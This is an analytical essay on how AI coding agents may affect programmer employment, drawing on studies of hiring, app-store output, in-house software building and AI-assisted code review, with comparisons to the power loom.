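The elasticity of demand needed to keep every programming job depends on how much of the cost of software is programmers' pay. Narayanan estimates that writing code is about a third of the job. If AI did all of that for free, each product would take a third less of programmers' time, so sales would have to rise by half to make up for it. If programmers' pay were the whole cost of software, the price would fall by a third, and an elasticity of 1 would be enough, as in the formula for cloth. But software companies also pay for sales, support and servers. If programmers' pay were half the cost, the price would fall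 by only a sixth, and the elasticity would have to be about 2.2, roughly Bessen's estimate for cotton cloth in 1810, when many people owned one set of clothes. Demand for software could be that elastic, but nobody has shown that it is.

App stores offer some direct evidence on supply and use. Demirer and colleagues report that new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. But the ratings and downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase. The share of iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

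This is good evidence that the surge of new apps has not found an audience, though the apps may be poor or people may need more time to discover them. It is a weak test of price elasticity, because many apps were already free and people have limited time to use their phones. Most programmers probably work on software that is sold to businesses or built inside them, and little of it appears in app stores.

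Some businesses have started to build software they used to buy. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) sets out when this makes sense. A customer who builds a tool pays to write, check, host and maintain it, move data into it and deal with its failures. A customer who buys one pays for the subscription and for fitting the product into its systems, and may find it hard to leave the vendor. Agents have cut the cost of writing software, but it is less clear how far they have cut the other costs.

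The evidence on what customers have done is mixed:

- In a McKinsey survey of May and June 2026, 32% of respondents said their organisation had passed up some software purchase because its own staff could make what they needed with coding agents. Respondents did not say how much money was involved or whether the tools worked.
- Among 13,338 developers who build software in-house and answered a Stack Overflow survey, 18.6% said they were replacing a paid supplier. Far more were writing small scripts or tools for their own team. These developers volunteered to answer, so they may not be typical.
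- In the American national accounts, packaged software rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. These are the firmest figures, but they value in-house software by what firms pay their developers. If the same staff built twice as much with agents, the share would not change.

Malo and colleagues also describe the Craft suite, an open-source attempt to reproduce twelve products such as Photoshop and Excel. In 12 days, its contributors and their agents made 11,760 commits and brought the code to 2.6 million lines. According to the project's own plans, the typical application is 50% ready for real work, so a customer would still face most of the costs that come after the code is written.

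Programmers may not lose work when organizations build their own software instead of buying it. A hospital that cancels a software subscription may hire developers to maintain its own tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that most software engineers already work outside the software industry. The hospital may instead leave the job to a technically minded administrator with an AI agent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect otherwise, because earlier languages such as COBOL and SQL did not let everyone program, as people had hoped. But people had to learn those languages, while agents take instructions in ordinary English, so the precedent is imperfect.

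Freelancers may be feeling the change sooner. In its latest reported quarter, Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelance work, had 21.9% fewer active buyers and 15.5% less marketplace revenue than a year earlier. Its managers partly blamed AI. The number of clients at Upwork, a rival, fell by 4.1%. Both sites sell many services besides programming, so these figures are only weak evidence about developers.

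### Whether firms that adopted AI hired more programmers

Chen and Stratton could not attribute any significant change in employment to AI. With AI agents, they could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in a firm's total employment. Their estimate for engineers alone is much less precise, and they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%.

Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) has stronger evidence on hiring. It covers 5,414 multinational firms that together employ 38% of American programmers. All of them were already paying GitHub customers when Copilot went on sale to large organisations in January 2023. Large firms find it troublesome to approve new software, and approving Copilot was easier when their GitHub contract was due for review. GitHub and its customers had set the review dates before Copilot existed, so whether a firm's review came early or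 late was close to random.

A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than a firm still waiting for its review, and it was hiring 7.6% fewer technical staff. Among firms that adopted because of the review, the estimated reduction is 29%, which for a typical firm means about 39 technical hires a quarter instead of 55. The reviews had no effect on hiring before Copilot was on sale, or on the hiring of accountants afterwards, so it is unlikely that they simply coincided with budget cuts.

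The firms did not lose staff any faster, and their technical headcount did not measurably change. Sixteen fewer hires a quarter is 64 fewer a year, or 0.8% of the average firm's 8,000 employees. Chen and Stratton could not have detected a change that small with their figures, so the two studies are compatible. The shortfall would grow if hiring stayed low for several years.

Raymond and Dillon also found that early adopters were already hiring more people than other firms before Copilot went on sale. Chen and Stratton assume that, without AI, early adopters would have followed the same trend as other firms. If their early adopters were also growing faster, that growth may have hidden some of AI's effect on jobs.

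At firms whose reviews led them to adopt Copilot, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. New hires into experienced posts had about 1.3 more years of potential experience than before. The fall in junior hiring fits the payroll evidence on young workers. It also points to Copilot as a cause, since the timing of the reviews was unrelated to interest rates or a glut of graduates.

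The study ends in June 2025 and covers a tool that mostly suggested code, so it provides little evidence about agents. Programmers whom these firms did not hire may have found work elsewhere. One author works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though a finding that Copilot cuts hiring is unlikely to help Microsoft promote it. The study is still the best evidence on this step, and it shows that cheaper code reduced hiring at large firms in the first year.

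*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, finds that the number of coders across the economy is still growing, but much more slowly since the release of ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor put the slowdown in the paper's results at about 3 percentage points a year. Coders' dependence on struggling industries does not explain the slowdown. But the post-pandemic correction in technology hiring began at about the same time, so AI may not account for all of it.

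### The argument that deciding and delivering stay human

Narayanan and Kapoor explain these small effects with a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then test it, connect it to other systems, maintain it and answer for it when it fails. AI has shortened the middle step. In surveys from before coding agents, developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time writing code, so much of the job would remain even if AI could write perfect code instantly.

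They expect the outer layers, deciding and delivery, to last for different reasons. Deciding depends on knowing users, markets and the firm's priorities. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, competitors can hand it over too, so doing so gives a firm no advantage and people move on to harder decisions. Delivery needs an accountable person, and law and custom could still require one even if AI became reliable enough to work alone. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

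*AI and the 'skinny hamburger, fat bun' problem* (Lichtenberg, July 2026) reports Narayanan's view that the outer layers of software work are "arguably expanding", because cheaper code makes it easier to start projects and harder to keep up with checking them. A manager at Yahoo Finance said that a team there had released more than 100 features in two months and that delivery was now the main bottleneck.

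Narayanan and Kapoor also examined layoffs that companies had attributed to AI. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and its founder cited AI. But Block's headcount had more than tripled during the pandemic, and the company was under financial pressure. Snap cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April, but an activist investor had been demanding savings, and many of the cuts fell on one division. When Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press blamed AI, but the chief executive denied it. Since March 2025, New York State has asked firms to tick a box on mass-layoff notices if AI was a cause. By late May 2026, one company had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

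The case studies are persuasive, but the box on the New York form is weaker evidence, because a firm gains nothing by ticking it. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. They take this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories, but the people cut in anticipation still lost their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that AI reduces jobs mainly through slower hiring, so their case against the layoff stories does little to show that programmers' jobs are safe.

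The argument about accountability has a similar gap. A law may require a person to approve a change without limiting how many changes one person can approve. A crane also needs an operator, yet one operator does the work of many labourers. The paper also says that the outer layers resist AI for reasons other than its limited abilities, but part of its case for human testing is that today's AI is unreliable, a reason that would disappear if AI improved.

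### Whether agents can check code as well as write it

A power loom always needed somebody to tend it, so cheaper cloth brought jobs into the mills. AI agents may not leave programmers a similar role. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026), a conceptual chapter without measurements, describes a loop in which agents plan the work, write the code, check the results and choose the next task, while people set the goals and quality standards.

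Demirer and colleagues' figures show that agents have moved beyond writing lines. This table sets what their rule would allow if AI supplied unlimited code and did nothing else against what developers achieved with agents that work alongside them:

| Stage | Largest gain if AI only writes code | Measured gain with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 59% | 187% |
| Commits | 32% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 20% | 65% |
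| Projects | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 9% | 20% |

If the rule is roughly right, the agents must have been helping with later stages too. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards the end of the process and that the gap between code and finished software may narrow. The table shows agents preparing changes, but it doesn't show that they can replace the person who approves those changes.

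The most direct evidence comes from one company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the firm's developers and 196,212 pull requests up to April 2026. The firm reached its target in the tenth month, and by then about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-written. The study attributes a rise of about 46% per developer to each person's own use of AI. It couldn't determine how much of the rest, which reached everyone at once, came from better models.

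The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The firm gave much of the difference to AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

People still reviewed more code than before. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were about 310 at the end, and human reviews rose from 89 to about 210. Human reviews with a comment rose from about 39 to 65, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. Reviews with comments grew only as fast as the number of reviewers, so people seem to have reached the limit of how much they could check carefully.

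Code quality did not visibly suffer. Developers undid about the same share of changes as before, or slightly fewer, and were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss security holes and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Developers who adopted AI produced 44% more in newer projects but 12% more in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Most firms with old systems should expect smaller gains than this firm's.

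Other evidence is weaker. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites GitHub's claims that its Copilot reviewer has carried out more than 60 million reviews and that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on its platform. GitHub sells the tool, and a person may also have worked on the reviews that involved an agent. Jellyfish, which supplied Chen and Stratton's data, gave 18 of its own engineers an AI reviewer and reports that their pull requests more than doubled. This would be expected if review had been limiting their output, but the group was tiny and Jellyfish sells tools for measuring engineers' work.

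Epoch AI, a research group, used language models to estimate how long each merged pull request from 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex coding agent would have taken without AI. On 8% of the days a contributor worked in the second quarter of 2026, the code that person merged would have taken an experienced engineer more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on the time saved, since people build more when building is easy. The estimates also don't show how much of that code a person read closely.

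Agents can therefore do part of the checking, and at one firm they now take part in most of it. A milder version of this happened in weaving mills when the weft fork took over part of the weaver's watching, and the number of weavers then depended on how much cloth people bought. Similarly, if agents halve the human checking that each code change needs, the same number of reviewers will stay busy only if developers ship twice as many changes and customers want them.

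### How fast the change is coming

Power looms took sixty years to go from Cartwright's patent of 1785 to weaving 95% of British cotton cloth. AI tools have spread much faster. At the firms Raymond and Dillon studied, Copilot adoption rose from zero to 62% in two and a half years.

AI coding tools are also improving faster than the power loom did. Between 1802 and 1860, the speed of a power loom increased a little under sixfold. METR measures AI agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Malo and colleagues calculate from METR's data that this length has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, which is about a sevenfold increase each year. It was 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 17 hours for a model released in April 2026, though 17 hours is slightly beyond what METR can measure reliably. At an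 80% success rate, the same model could complete tasks of only about 3 hours.

These two rates measure different things. A loom that ran twice as fast wove nearly twice as much cloth, whereas agents that can take on tasks hundreds of times longer have raised releases by only 20% to 30%. Firms also need time to reorganise. Narayanan expects this to take decades, and compares it with the forty years it took to rebuild factories around electric power.

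The effect on jobs depends most on how quickly firms hand over checking to AI, and the one firm with good records did so quickly. Within months of the June 2025 target, its AI reviewers covered more pull requests than its human reviewers. American mills were slower to automate checking. In the 1860s, half a century after the first American power looms, most still ran their looms without a weft fork. If other firms move as fast as this one, checking code will have changed as much as writing it before most of today's programmers retire.
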